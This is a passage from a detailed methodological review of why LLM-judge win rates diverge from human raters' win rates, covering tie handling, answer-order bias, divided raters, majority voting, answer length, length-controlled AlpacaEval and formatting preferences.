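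| Treatment of ties | Judges' majority | Raters' majority | Raters minus judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins as a share of all comparisons | 63.3% | 50.7% | −12.7 points |
| A tie counts as half a win | 75.0% | 71.0% | −4.0 points |
| Ties dropped | 82.6% | 85.4% | +2.8 points |

The judges appear to favour the trained model much more than the raters do on the first line, but slightly less on the last. With ties dropped, the two percentages are also based on different sets of comparisons, 115 for the judges and 89 for the raters.

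Two evaluators who perceive the same differences in quality can report different win rates just because they have different thresholds for calling a tie. Suppose the differences follow a normal curve centred half a standard deviation in favour of model A. The first evaluator never calls a tie and prefers A in 69% of comparisons. The second calls a tie whenever the difference is smaller than half a standard deviation, which gives A 50% wins, 34% ties and 16% losses. The second evaluator seems less favourable to A than the first if only wins count (50%) and more favourable if ties are dropped (76%). Counting each tie as half a win gives 67%, close to the first evaluator's 69%.

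Fitting this simple model to Weng and colleagues' results suggests that, if ties had not been allowed, a majority of judges would have preferred the trained model in about 77% of comparisons and a majority of raters in about 75%. If this simple model is roughly right, nearly all of the 12.7-point gap in wins arises because the raters were more willing to call a tie.

Majority voting also widened the gap a little. With ties counted as half wins, the four judges individually gave the trained model win rates of 70.0% to 73.7%, and the three raters gave it 68.7% to 71.7%. The two groups' averages are less than two points apart, but their majority votes are four points apart. Weng and colleagues describe the exercise as a diagnostic check rather than a statistically powered human evaluation, and a difference of two to four points on 150 prompts is well within what chance could produce.

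Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, found an even larger difference in the use of ties. Their method, PRO, trains a language model on rankings of several answers instead of pairs. They compared a PRO-trained model's answers with the answers that people had preferred in the original dataset. On Helpful-online, one of the dataset's four parts, GPT-4 gave PRO 27.5% wins, 12.5% ties and 60% losses, while human raters gave it 20% wins, 50% ties and 30% losses. PRO lost more often than it won with both judges, but by a much wider margin with GPT-4. Counting ties as half wins gives PRO a win rate of 34% with GPT-4 and 45% with the raters. Dropping ties gives 31% and 40%, so some of the difference remains either way.

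The 11-point gap probably rests on very few prompts. The paper does not give the number, but the raters' percentages for each part are all multiples of five, which suggests 20 prompts per part. The gap would then amount to about two prompts. On the part that tests harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred PRO by 60% to 35%, while the raters preferred the dataset's answers by 25% to 20%, a difference of one prompt if there were 20. Over all four parts, the raters gave PRO 22.5% wins and 21.25% losses, or 18 wins and 17 losses if there were 80 prompts. Song and colleagues write that both GPT-4 and the raters "significantly" favoured PRO, but the raters' figures do not support this.

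### Answer order

A judge that decides on content alone should choose the same answer when experimenters swap the order. If its two verdicts conflict, it chose either the first position twice or the second position twice. An undecided judge would do each about equally often, so a clear surplus of one kind indicates a position bias. Repeating the comparison in the same order does not reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues found that judges in 2026 could be highly consistent on repetition and still have a severe position bias.

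Suppose that a judge simply picks the first answer in a share *s* of comparisons, and in the rest prefers model A at a rate *q*. If A always comes first, its win rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*, and if it always comes second, the win rate is (1 − *s*)*q*. The average of the two is

½ + (1 − *s*)(*q* − ½)

With *s* at 30% and *q* at 70%, A wins 79% of comparisons when it comes first, 49% when it comes second, and 64% on average. Averaging removes the advantage of the first position but leaves the win rate closer to 50% than *q* is. Once the order is balanced, a position bias of this kind can make a judge's margin narrower than the raters', but it cannot change the winner except by chance.

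In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave conflicting verdicts on 58.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Counting each conflict as half a win narrows the possible range of a model's averaged win rate to between 29% and 71%, however good or bad the model is.

Researchers record conflicting verdicts in different ways. Weng and colleagues counted them as ties, whereas Song and colleagues averaged the two runs, so that a conflict became half a win and half a loss. This is probably one reason why GPT-4 seemed to call so few ties in the PRO study. If ties count as half wins, both methods give the same win rate. If ties are dropped, they do not, which is another reason to count them as halves. (A win in one order and a tie in the other can still cause a difference, because Weng and colleagues counted that as a full win.)

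Raters usually see each pair in only one order, so both studies shuffled the answers. Shuffling cancels any position bias on average but leaves some extra noise.

### When raters are divided

Raters can disagree without being careless or confused. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large datasets of human preferences between pairs of answers. Opinion diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each. These figures exclude pairs on which the annotators had only slight preferences.

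The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed, and could assign a pair more than one cause. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Other causes included formatting and questions with more than one sensible reading. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. These percentages are uncertain because the three researchers who classified the pairs agreed only moderately. But most of the disagreements seem to reflect differences in what people want rather than mistakes.

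A judge could report such a division by calling a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested one with the instructions used for Arena-Hard and counted how often it named a winner:

| Raters' opinion | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner at least as often on pairs where the raters were strongly divided as on pairs where they agreed. The fact that it names a winner is therefore weak evidence that people share a preference.

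When raters are evenly divided, a judge that tends to favour one model can create a gap in win rates without ever going against a majority. Suppose that raters split evenly on 30% of comparisons and the judge chooses the same model in three quarters of them. The judge's win rate for that model will be 7.5 points higher than the raters', even if the judge and raters agree on every other comparison. If the judge instead chose each model equally often on the divided comparisons, its choices would cancel out.

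Zhang and colleagues found consistent preferences of this kind. When people disagreed over whether a model should comply with a questionable request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. On ambiguous questions, a judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. A model trained to ask first would do badly with such a judge, although many people might welcome the question.

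Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. This would make the results easier to interpret, but it would also remove a good part of what users care about and make judges and raters seem to agree more than they do. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* instead keeps the disagreement and compares the judge with the whole spread of human opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, also question the usual practice of merging several ratings into one "gold" label, since the criteria may have more than one valid interpretation.

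Combining votes by majority also changes the human win rate. If 60% of people prefer model A's answer on every question, A gets 60% of individual votes. With three randomly chosen raters per question, it wins the majority on 65% of questions, and with seven raters on 71%. People's preferences are the same in each case, so a judge's win rate may match the human one or differ from it by about ten points depending on how many people voted and how the researchers combined the votes.

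### Majority votes and single raters

Comparing a judge with the raters' majority, but the raters only with one another, makes the judge look better than it should, because a majority vote is easier to agree with than a single person. Suppose 80% of people prefer the same answer on each question. Two randomly chosen people will agree 68% of the time, but one person will agree with the majority of three others 74% of the time. A judge that behaved like a randomly chosen person would therefore appear six points better than the raters.

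Two experiments on images show how much it matters whether a judge is compared with the majority of a group or with each person in it. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge scored 168 images. The judge's kappa was 0.73 with the majority of the four, but only 0.53 to 0.58 with each of them individually. Pairs of people averaged 0.53, so the judge agreed with individuals about as well as another person did. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had kappas of 0.57 to 0.61 with three individual annotators, slightly below the annotators' 0.64 to 0.68 with each other.

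*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applies the matched baseline described earlier to ratings of software texts, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits rating scales. Nine students rated the readability of code. A held-out student had an alpha of 0.40 with the pooled rating of the other eight, while a judge had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled human rating. That difference is not statistically significant. The judge appears better than a person only when its 0.28 is compared with the students' alpha with one another, which was 0.23.

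A model judge's lead over human raters can look largest on the items that people dispute most. Six raters scored commit messages, which describe changes to code, on qualities including how well they explained the reason for the change. On the most disputed half, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating (alpha) was 0.63, while agreement among the raters was 0.40. But a held-out rater's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.57, and the 0.06 difference from GPT-4 could be chance.

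Even a matched baseline can mislead if researchers use the same ratings to choose the disputed items and to calculate the baseline. Those raters are bound to agree poorly on the chosen items, but a judge whose ratings weren't used in the selection doesn't have that disadvantage. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the matched baseline by 0.43. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected items on which the other raters disagreed. The human "judge" had a similar lead, 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, so selecting disputed items this way can evidently make an ordinary rater appear better than the human baseline.

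The public data can distort the baseline in the opposite direction. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), HelpSteer2 and its successor release labels from only the three annotators who agreed most, out of as many as five. Human agreement calculated from these labels will be too high, which may make the judge look worse by comparison.

### How many comparisons need two labels?

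Measuring agreement requires items that at least two evaluators have labelled. For an agreement rate of 70%, about 80 such items give a margin of ±10 points, and about 320 give ±5 points. In an evenly balanced two-way choice, the margin for kappa is twice as wide, or about ±0.10 with 320 items.

The same people don't have to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator, designed for cases where each annotator labels only a few items. In its simulations, the results hardly changed whether each annotator labelled one item or all of them. But the test needed more items when each item had few labels, or when annotators could choose between only two answers. According to the paper, no test based on human labels can detect a bias that the judge and the humans share.

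High agreement between annotators may not hold up when it is measured on only a few shared responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, originally reported a kappa of 0.71 among three annotators, which its author later could not reproduce. The figure apparently came from 18 responses, after the removal of a fourth annotator who agreed with none of the others. Kappa was 0.54 between the two main annotators on 50 responses they had both labelled, and 0.31 among all five annotators on the responses they had all labelled.

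## How much of the gap does answer length explain?

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and researchers often suspect this preference when a model-judged win rate looks too high. People tend to prefer longer answers too, so length causes the two win rates to disagree only where the judge's preference is stronger or weaker than the raters'. For example, if the judge and the raters both choose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, length creates no gap, even when one model always writes more.

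The size of the gap also depends on which model writes the longer answers. Suppose that model A's answer is the longer one in a share *L* of comparisons, and that the judge chooses the longer answer δ percentage points more often than the raters do, whichever model wrote it. Length then raises the judge's win rate for A above the raters' by

δ(2*L* − 1)

If δ is five points and A writes the longer answer 80% of the time, the gap is three points. If each model writes the longer answer half the time, the judge's extra preference cancels out.

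Length bias is a preference for longer answers that their content doesn't justify. A judge's verdicts alone can't establish it, because a longer answer may be better. Human verdicts help, although people can also have a length bias.

### How much people and judges like length

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *POLYRATING*, estimated how much an answer's length affects its rating, in points, among human judges and with a model judge. They extended the Bradley–Terry model so that an answer's rating depends on both the model that wrote it and features such as length, which have the same effect for every model. They fitted this to human votes from Chatbot Arena and to a model judge's verdicts from WildBench, a test built from difficult requests by real users.

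The longer answer gained an average of 41 Elo points with the voters and 48 with the judge. Both effects are large, since 50 points separated the best model in Chatbot Arena from the tenth best at the time. The difference between them is small, because if the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, a 41-point gain gives a win rate of 56% and a 48-point gain gives 57%.

This comparison probably understates the disagreement, because the voters and the judge compared different pairs of answers. The fitted coefficient for length, which measures the strength of the preference at a fixed difference in length, was 131 for the voters and 252 for the judge. The WildBench answers differed less in length, which lowered the judge's average. With the voters' coefficient, length would have been worth about 25 points on the WildBench pairs instead of 48, or a win rate of 54% instead of 57%. This assumes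 the voters would have cared about length as much on WildBench's questions as on their own.

Readability and repetition had much smaller effects than length, but the voters and the judge reacted to them in opposite ways. Easily readable answers gained 11 points with the voters and lost 4 with the judge, while repetitive answers lost about 5 points with the voters and gained 9 with the judge. The voters and the judge were thus 15 points apart on readability and about 14 on repetition, compared with 8 on length. These are correlations in existing data, so they may partly reflect something else, such as the kind of question that tends to get repetitive answers.

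How a model writes is a poor guide to how much it values length as a judge. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh et al. (2024) asked eight models to write answers that deserved each score from 1 to 5. The models consistently wrote longer answers for higher scores, and length mattered more than any other factor in all three tasks, while people's priorities varied from task to task. The researchers then had the models choose between existing answers, and they ranked the factors by their influence on the models' choices. The highest correlation between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.82 for judging, compared with 0.29 for writing.

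### How a length-controlled win rate works

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change an AlpacaEval score. They told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gave the detailed answers a win rate of 64.3%. When they told the model to be concise, its win rate was 22.9%.

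Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It starts with a regression that predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to the baseline model *b* on prompt *x*:

logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/*s*) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms inside the brackets stand for the model, the length difference and the prompt:

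- θₘ − θ_b is the general advantage of the model over the baseline.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off, so extra length matters less and less as the difference grows. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψₘ − ψ_b measures how much more or less that difficulty affects the model than the baseline.

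Dubois and colleagues first estimate the prompt difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so a new entry does not change the scores of older ones. To remove the length term, they set Δ to zero, then average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that a baseline compared with itself gets 50% and swapping the two models changes a score of 30% to 70%.

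GPT-4's version of June 2023 shows how much this can matter. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the prompt term and suppose that every answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Suppose also that θₘ − θ_b is −0.84 and φ is 1.1. These coefficients are invented, but they come close to the published result:

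length term: 1.1 × tanh(−1) = −0.84

win rate with the length term: logistic(−0.84 − 0.84) = 16%

win rate without it: logistic(−0.84) = 30%

Correcting for length raises GPT-4's published win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. It lowers the win rate of a Mistral model that the company Snorkel trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, from 34.9% to 30.0%. The Snorkel model therefore goes from 19 points ahead of GPT-4 to 0.2 points behind.

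Across 38 models, the length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chance alone could plausibly produce an improvement this large (p = 0.07). Both correlations are high because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. They also reflect only the order of the models, not the margins between them.

Removing the effect of length improved the match with human voters, even though they also like longer answers. The judge's preference for length was probably so much stronger than theirs that removing it altogether came closer to their preference than leaving it in. Many of the models that lost most from the correction were open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models had exploited the judge's preference for length, since their developers may have trained them with AlpacaEval in mind.

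The correction can itself be exploited. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except the very good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model would then lose whenever its answer was short, and the regression would attribute those losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

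### The objection that longer answers contain more

A regression can't easily separate an answer's length from the information that makes it longer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward the information. When they pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times, the repeated version lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. GPT-4 was the judge in both cases, so it evidently did not prefer every kind of extra text.

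Hu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for concise answers, detailed answers, and answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. They had both people and GPT-4 judge each kind against GPT-4's ordinary answers on AlpacaEval. They also repeated the comparisons against new reference answers that GPT-4 had written to a similar length.

| GPT-4's instructions | Raters | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | Raters, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
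|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The judge's uncorrected win rates were within about five points of the raters' each time. The length-controlled win rates were 7 to 24 points away. In the last row, the correction turned a clear win into a narrow loss, which created a reversal.

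Human raters in this experiment cared about length at least as much as GPT-4 did. They gave the concise answers a win rate of 10.8%, compared with GPT-4's 16.0%. When Hu and colleagues matched the lengths, the human-judged win rate for the detailed, relevant and logical answers fell from 66.7% to 58.9%. Almost half of those answers' lead over 50% therefore depended on being longer than the reference.

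The experiment is an unusually hard test for the regression. One model wrote both sets of answers, and a single instruction changed both their length and their content. If nearly all the answers are longer than the baseline's, the regression has few pairs of equal length to fit, and the win rate at equal length is largely an extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues also designed the correction so that asking a model for more detail would have little effect on its score. By that standard, a result close to 50% for the same model with a different prompt means the correction worked as intended.

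The ordinary win rate is therefore the better guide to which answers people will choose, as long as the judge's preference for longer answers is about as strong as theirs. The length-corrected win rate is more useful for finding out whether a model has improved in ways other than writing more. It is not necessarily closer to human preference, although it may well give a better ranking of many different models.

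Matching lengths avoids the regression, but every answer is now compared with a different reference, and asking GPT-4 to write to a fixed length may change the quality of that reference. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Still, the average gap between the raters and the judge fell from 4.3 points to about one point when the lengths matched. In this small experiment, differences in length may have accounted for roughly three quarters of an already small gap.

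### Length in preference training

Training on human preferences often makes answers longer, so length can inflate the measured benefit. Hu and colleagues tested this with three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after DPO. DPO made the answers 39% to 45% longer.

| Model size | Gain from DPO, ordinary references | Gain from DPO, matched lengths | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 32% |
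| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 21% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 16% |

Most of the improvement remained at equal lengths, so DPO did more than make the answers longer. But all of these win rates came from GPT-4. People might also have rated the longer answers somewhat higher, so the part of the improvement that disappeared at equal lengths does not measure a gap between GPT-4 and human raters.

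Researchers still adjust for length in 2026. *Arena-Hard-v2* corrects for it in its Bradley–Terry ratings. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a way to train models without letting their answers grow too long, and tests it on a small Qwen model. On hard prompts, the correction lowered the new method's score from 20.4 to 17.3, with the same answers and the same judge verdicts. The corrected score was only 0.7 points above that of a model with much longer answers, a gap small enough that the choice of correction may matter more than the choice of training method.

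### Three studies from autumn 2026

Length can be strongly associated with a judge's verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four open models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

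Zarei and colleagues then required every summary to be about a tenth as long as its article. A program counted the words in each draft and reported how far the length was from the target, and the model rewrote the summary until it fit. Only four of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts. With lengths controlled, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, and winners were only about one word longer than losers on average.

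When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries still changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on position when it can barely tell two summaries apart. If so, controlling for length can make a comparison fairer but less decisive.

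No humans judged these summaries, so we can't conclude from the 74% that the judges overvalued length. A longer summary can cover more of the article, and readers might have chosen it just as often. The drop to 57% is ambiguous too, because shortening a draft also removes facts.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people on a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed. Twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models, did the same.

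On average, the model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did. For overall quality, the difference between judges and people was −0.2 points when the answers' lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long.

The difference also varied with the criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. It was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu. In Hindi, where people chose longer answers especially often, the judges chose them slightly less often than people did. That exception disappeared when Mikhailov and colleagues left out three small judges that often failed to give a usable verdict.

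These are the most direct figures for the gap, but they have two limitations. Only one person labelled each pair, with a second person reviewing the label, so we can't tell how much people varied in their preference for length. The longer answers also differed in content, so the gap may exist because the judges valued additional information more than the annotators did, rather than because they valued length itself.

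Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, kept the information constant and changed only the wording. They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, but they also tested seven ordinary language models as judges, five of them from 2026. They used 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo padded one answer in each pair with redundant sentences.

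All five 2026 judges were less likely to prefer an answer when it was padded. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the question did, while padding the worse answer changed at most three. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, was more likely to prefer a padded answer. None of the 2026 judges had a position bias by the study's standard, which required clear evidence of at least five wrongly changed verdicts per 100.

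Lukassen and colleagues count the reaction to padding as verbosity bias because the prompt told the judges to ignore length. That reaction might not create a gap with human raters, since many people dislike padding too. The answer to one question about prices ended with "the pen's a dollar, dude", and some readers would probably prefer it to a correct answer that made the same point in five sentences. The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether the judges penalized padding too much.

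Mikhailov and colleagues' results are compatible with Lukassen and colleagues'. Mikhailov and colleagues used answers of naturally different lengths, where the longer one often contained more, while Lukassen and colleagues added words without adding information. A judge can reward detail more than people do and still penalize repetition. The judges also differed, as most of the 2026 models in the second study were newer than those in the first. Zarei and colleagues' order effects also came from older models, including GPT-4o-mini, which may be why answer order mattered so much more in their study.

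### How large a gap can length produce?

The figures from *PRIMEAPE* give a rough idea of how much length widens the gap in an alignment experiment. If the judge picks the longer answer 4.7 points more often than the raters do, and the new model writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons, the judge's win rate will be 2.8 points above the raters'. If the new model always writes the longer answer, the gap is 4.7 points. It could reach about nine points if the new model's answers were always at least twice as long as the other model's. When the two models write answers of similar length, length should produce hardly any gap.

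A gap of three to five points is about what chance typically produces with 100 or 150 comparisons, and it can change the winner only in a close contest. Some judges will favor longer answers more strongly than the average of these twelve. In the DPO study, GPT-4 preferred longer summaries than people did, and asking it to favor concise ones reduced the gap between its judgments and theirs from eleven points to four.

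Length may also have contributed to the disagreement over Guanaco 7B and 13B, where human raters ranked the 7B model higher and GPT-4 ranked the 13B model higher. On AlpacaEval, the 13B model wrote longer answers, averaging 1,774 characters against 1,364. Its win rate was 3.5%, compared with 2.9% for the 7B model. Correcting for length lowered the 13B model's win rate to 3.0% and left the 7B model's unchanged. This is weak evidence, because the differences are tiny and AlpacaEval used different prompts from the tournament.

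Length can't explain the much larger gap over the short stories, where the judge favoured DeepSeek-R1's longer stories even though it tended to give longer stories lower scores. Experimenters can make the same check whenever they know the lengths of the answers. If a judge tends to give longer answers higher scores, but favours the model with shorter answers more than the raters do, something other than length must be causing the gap.

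## Do judges and people reward different styles?

Two answers of the same length can differ greatly in style. One may have headings, bullet points and a cheerful tone, while the other is plain prose. As with length, these features make the two win rates differ only if the model judge rewards them more or less than the human raters do.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, put this into an equation. They suppose that every pair of answers has a hidden score for how strongly people prefer one over the other, and that the judge's score is

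judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

The feature could be the amount of bold text. If γ is zero, the judge has no preference for or against it beyond what people have. β measures how strongly the judge reacts to the differences that people care about. A judge with a high β likes the same answers as people but chooses them more consistently, which widens the margin without changing the winner. If people choose a style 57% of the time and β is 3, the judge will choose it 70% of the time, leaving ties aside. Maia Polo and colleagues also point out that removing a judge's preference can make it agree with people less if they share that preference.

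### Formatting and tone in human votes

People do reward formatting. One estimate of how much comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. LMSYS added four features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature entered as a relative difference,

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

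so 20 extra words matter far more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise evenly matched opponent would win 56% of the time, while the same difference in lists would give a win rate just under 51%. When length is left out of the model, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, because longer answers also tend to have more formatting.

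Even so, adjusting for formatting alone moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Ratings on the leaderboard were close, with five models sharing sixth place, so a small change in rating could move a model many ranks. LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational, so the style adjustment, like the one for length, may remove some real differences in quality along with the effect of style.

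Tone matters to voters as well. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by LMArena (now Arena) in April 2025, used a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers won 64% of their contests against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

These win rates overstate the effect of tone because they don't control for which models wrote the cheerful answers or how long those answers were. In a regression that controls for both, the coefficients for tone range from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

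The adjustment lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers can evidently tailor a model's style to human voters too.

Anyone who checks a judge against Chatbot Arena therefore has to choose between the ordinary ranking and the style-controlled one. Neither shows whether a judge cares more about style than people do, because that requires people and the judge to evaluate the same answers. (Dekoninck and colleagues' estimates for readability have the same limitation.)

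### The same content with and without markdown

Chatbots usually format their answers in markdown, a notation that uses symbols such as asterisks and hash signs to produce bold text, bullet points and headings. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions twice, once in markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders and could call a tie.

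Soumik and a volunteer then read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time.

| Evaluator | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs | Markdown's win rate, 50 pairs in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 84% |
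| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 55% |

The last column converts Soumik's scores into win rates, counting each tie as half a win. Markdown's win rate is 13 to 31 points higher with four of the judges than with the two people, and about the same with GPT-4o as with the people.

The human figure is weak evidence. Its 95% interval is about ±13 points, and one of the two annotators was the author, Soumik, who knew what the study was testing. The two annotators chose the same version only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. The annotators saw the formatted page, whereas a language model reads the formatting symbols. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference is well above even the top of the human interval.

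The judges' preference also varied by subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Headings and lists probably help more in a technical explanation than in a story, so part of the judges' preference for markdown may be reasonable. Soumik does not give the human choices by subject, and 30 pairs would be too few to divide among five subjects.

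In an alignment experiment, this preference would matter most if training changed how often a model used markdown. If the new model always used it and the old one never did, and their content was equally good, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the new model a win rate about 31 points higher than people would. In practice, the answers would also differ in content, so formatting would decide fewer of the comparisons.

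### What developers want from code

A preference between two pieces of code can also depend on style, such as how much explanation accompanies the code and how explicitly each step is written. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 judges predicted developers' choices: seven general language models, four models trained specially as judges, and two reward models. The developers had made their choices while working, in three settings with about 500 comparisons each. In code completion, a model fills in the next piece of a program. In instructed editing, it changes a passage the developer has selected, and in chat it answers a question.

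| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts only | Best judge, all comparisons | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Instructed editing | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

The paper's main result, that the best judges were 6 to 18 points better than chance, comes from the first column of figures, which leaves out every comparison in which the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. This can exclude a large share of the pairs. Atla Selene 1, the best judge for chat, seems to have given a consistent verdict on only about 36% of them. The second column appears to count inconsistent verdicts as errors, and by that measure no judge reached 50% on instructed editing.

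The last column shows how often the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the developer's original choice. Even other people often disagreed with the developer, so 100% is not a realistic target for a judge. But this column has only 30 examples per setting, so the 70.0% for chat is too uncertain to show that people did better than the best judge's 67.4%.

To find out what the judges valued, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each setting, using a language model and comments from three engineers. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair better satisfied each criterion. The researchers ran separate regressions to estimate how much weight the developers and each judge gave each criterion.

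In code completion, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code followed the expected logic, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In one example, the program had to count, for each day, how many previous days in a row had a stock price no higher than that day's. One completion handled the first day as a separate case, and the other handled it in the general loop. The developer chose the first completion, which was more explicit, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the second.

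In chat, the judges tended to prefer longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Developers also gave more weight to details specific to their own problem. The results were less uniform for editing, where two judges valued clarity significantly less than developers did and one valued it significantly more.

These differences are less certain than they look. Of the 390 comparisons (30 criteria for each of 13 judges), 35 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The test for individual judges also treats the developers' weights as exact, although they are estimates from about 500 choices. If the estimate for clarity in code completion is too high, all the judges will seem to undervalue clarity, so several judges differing in the same direction does not independently confirm the difference.

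### Data reports with charts

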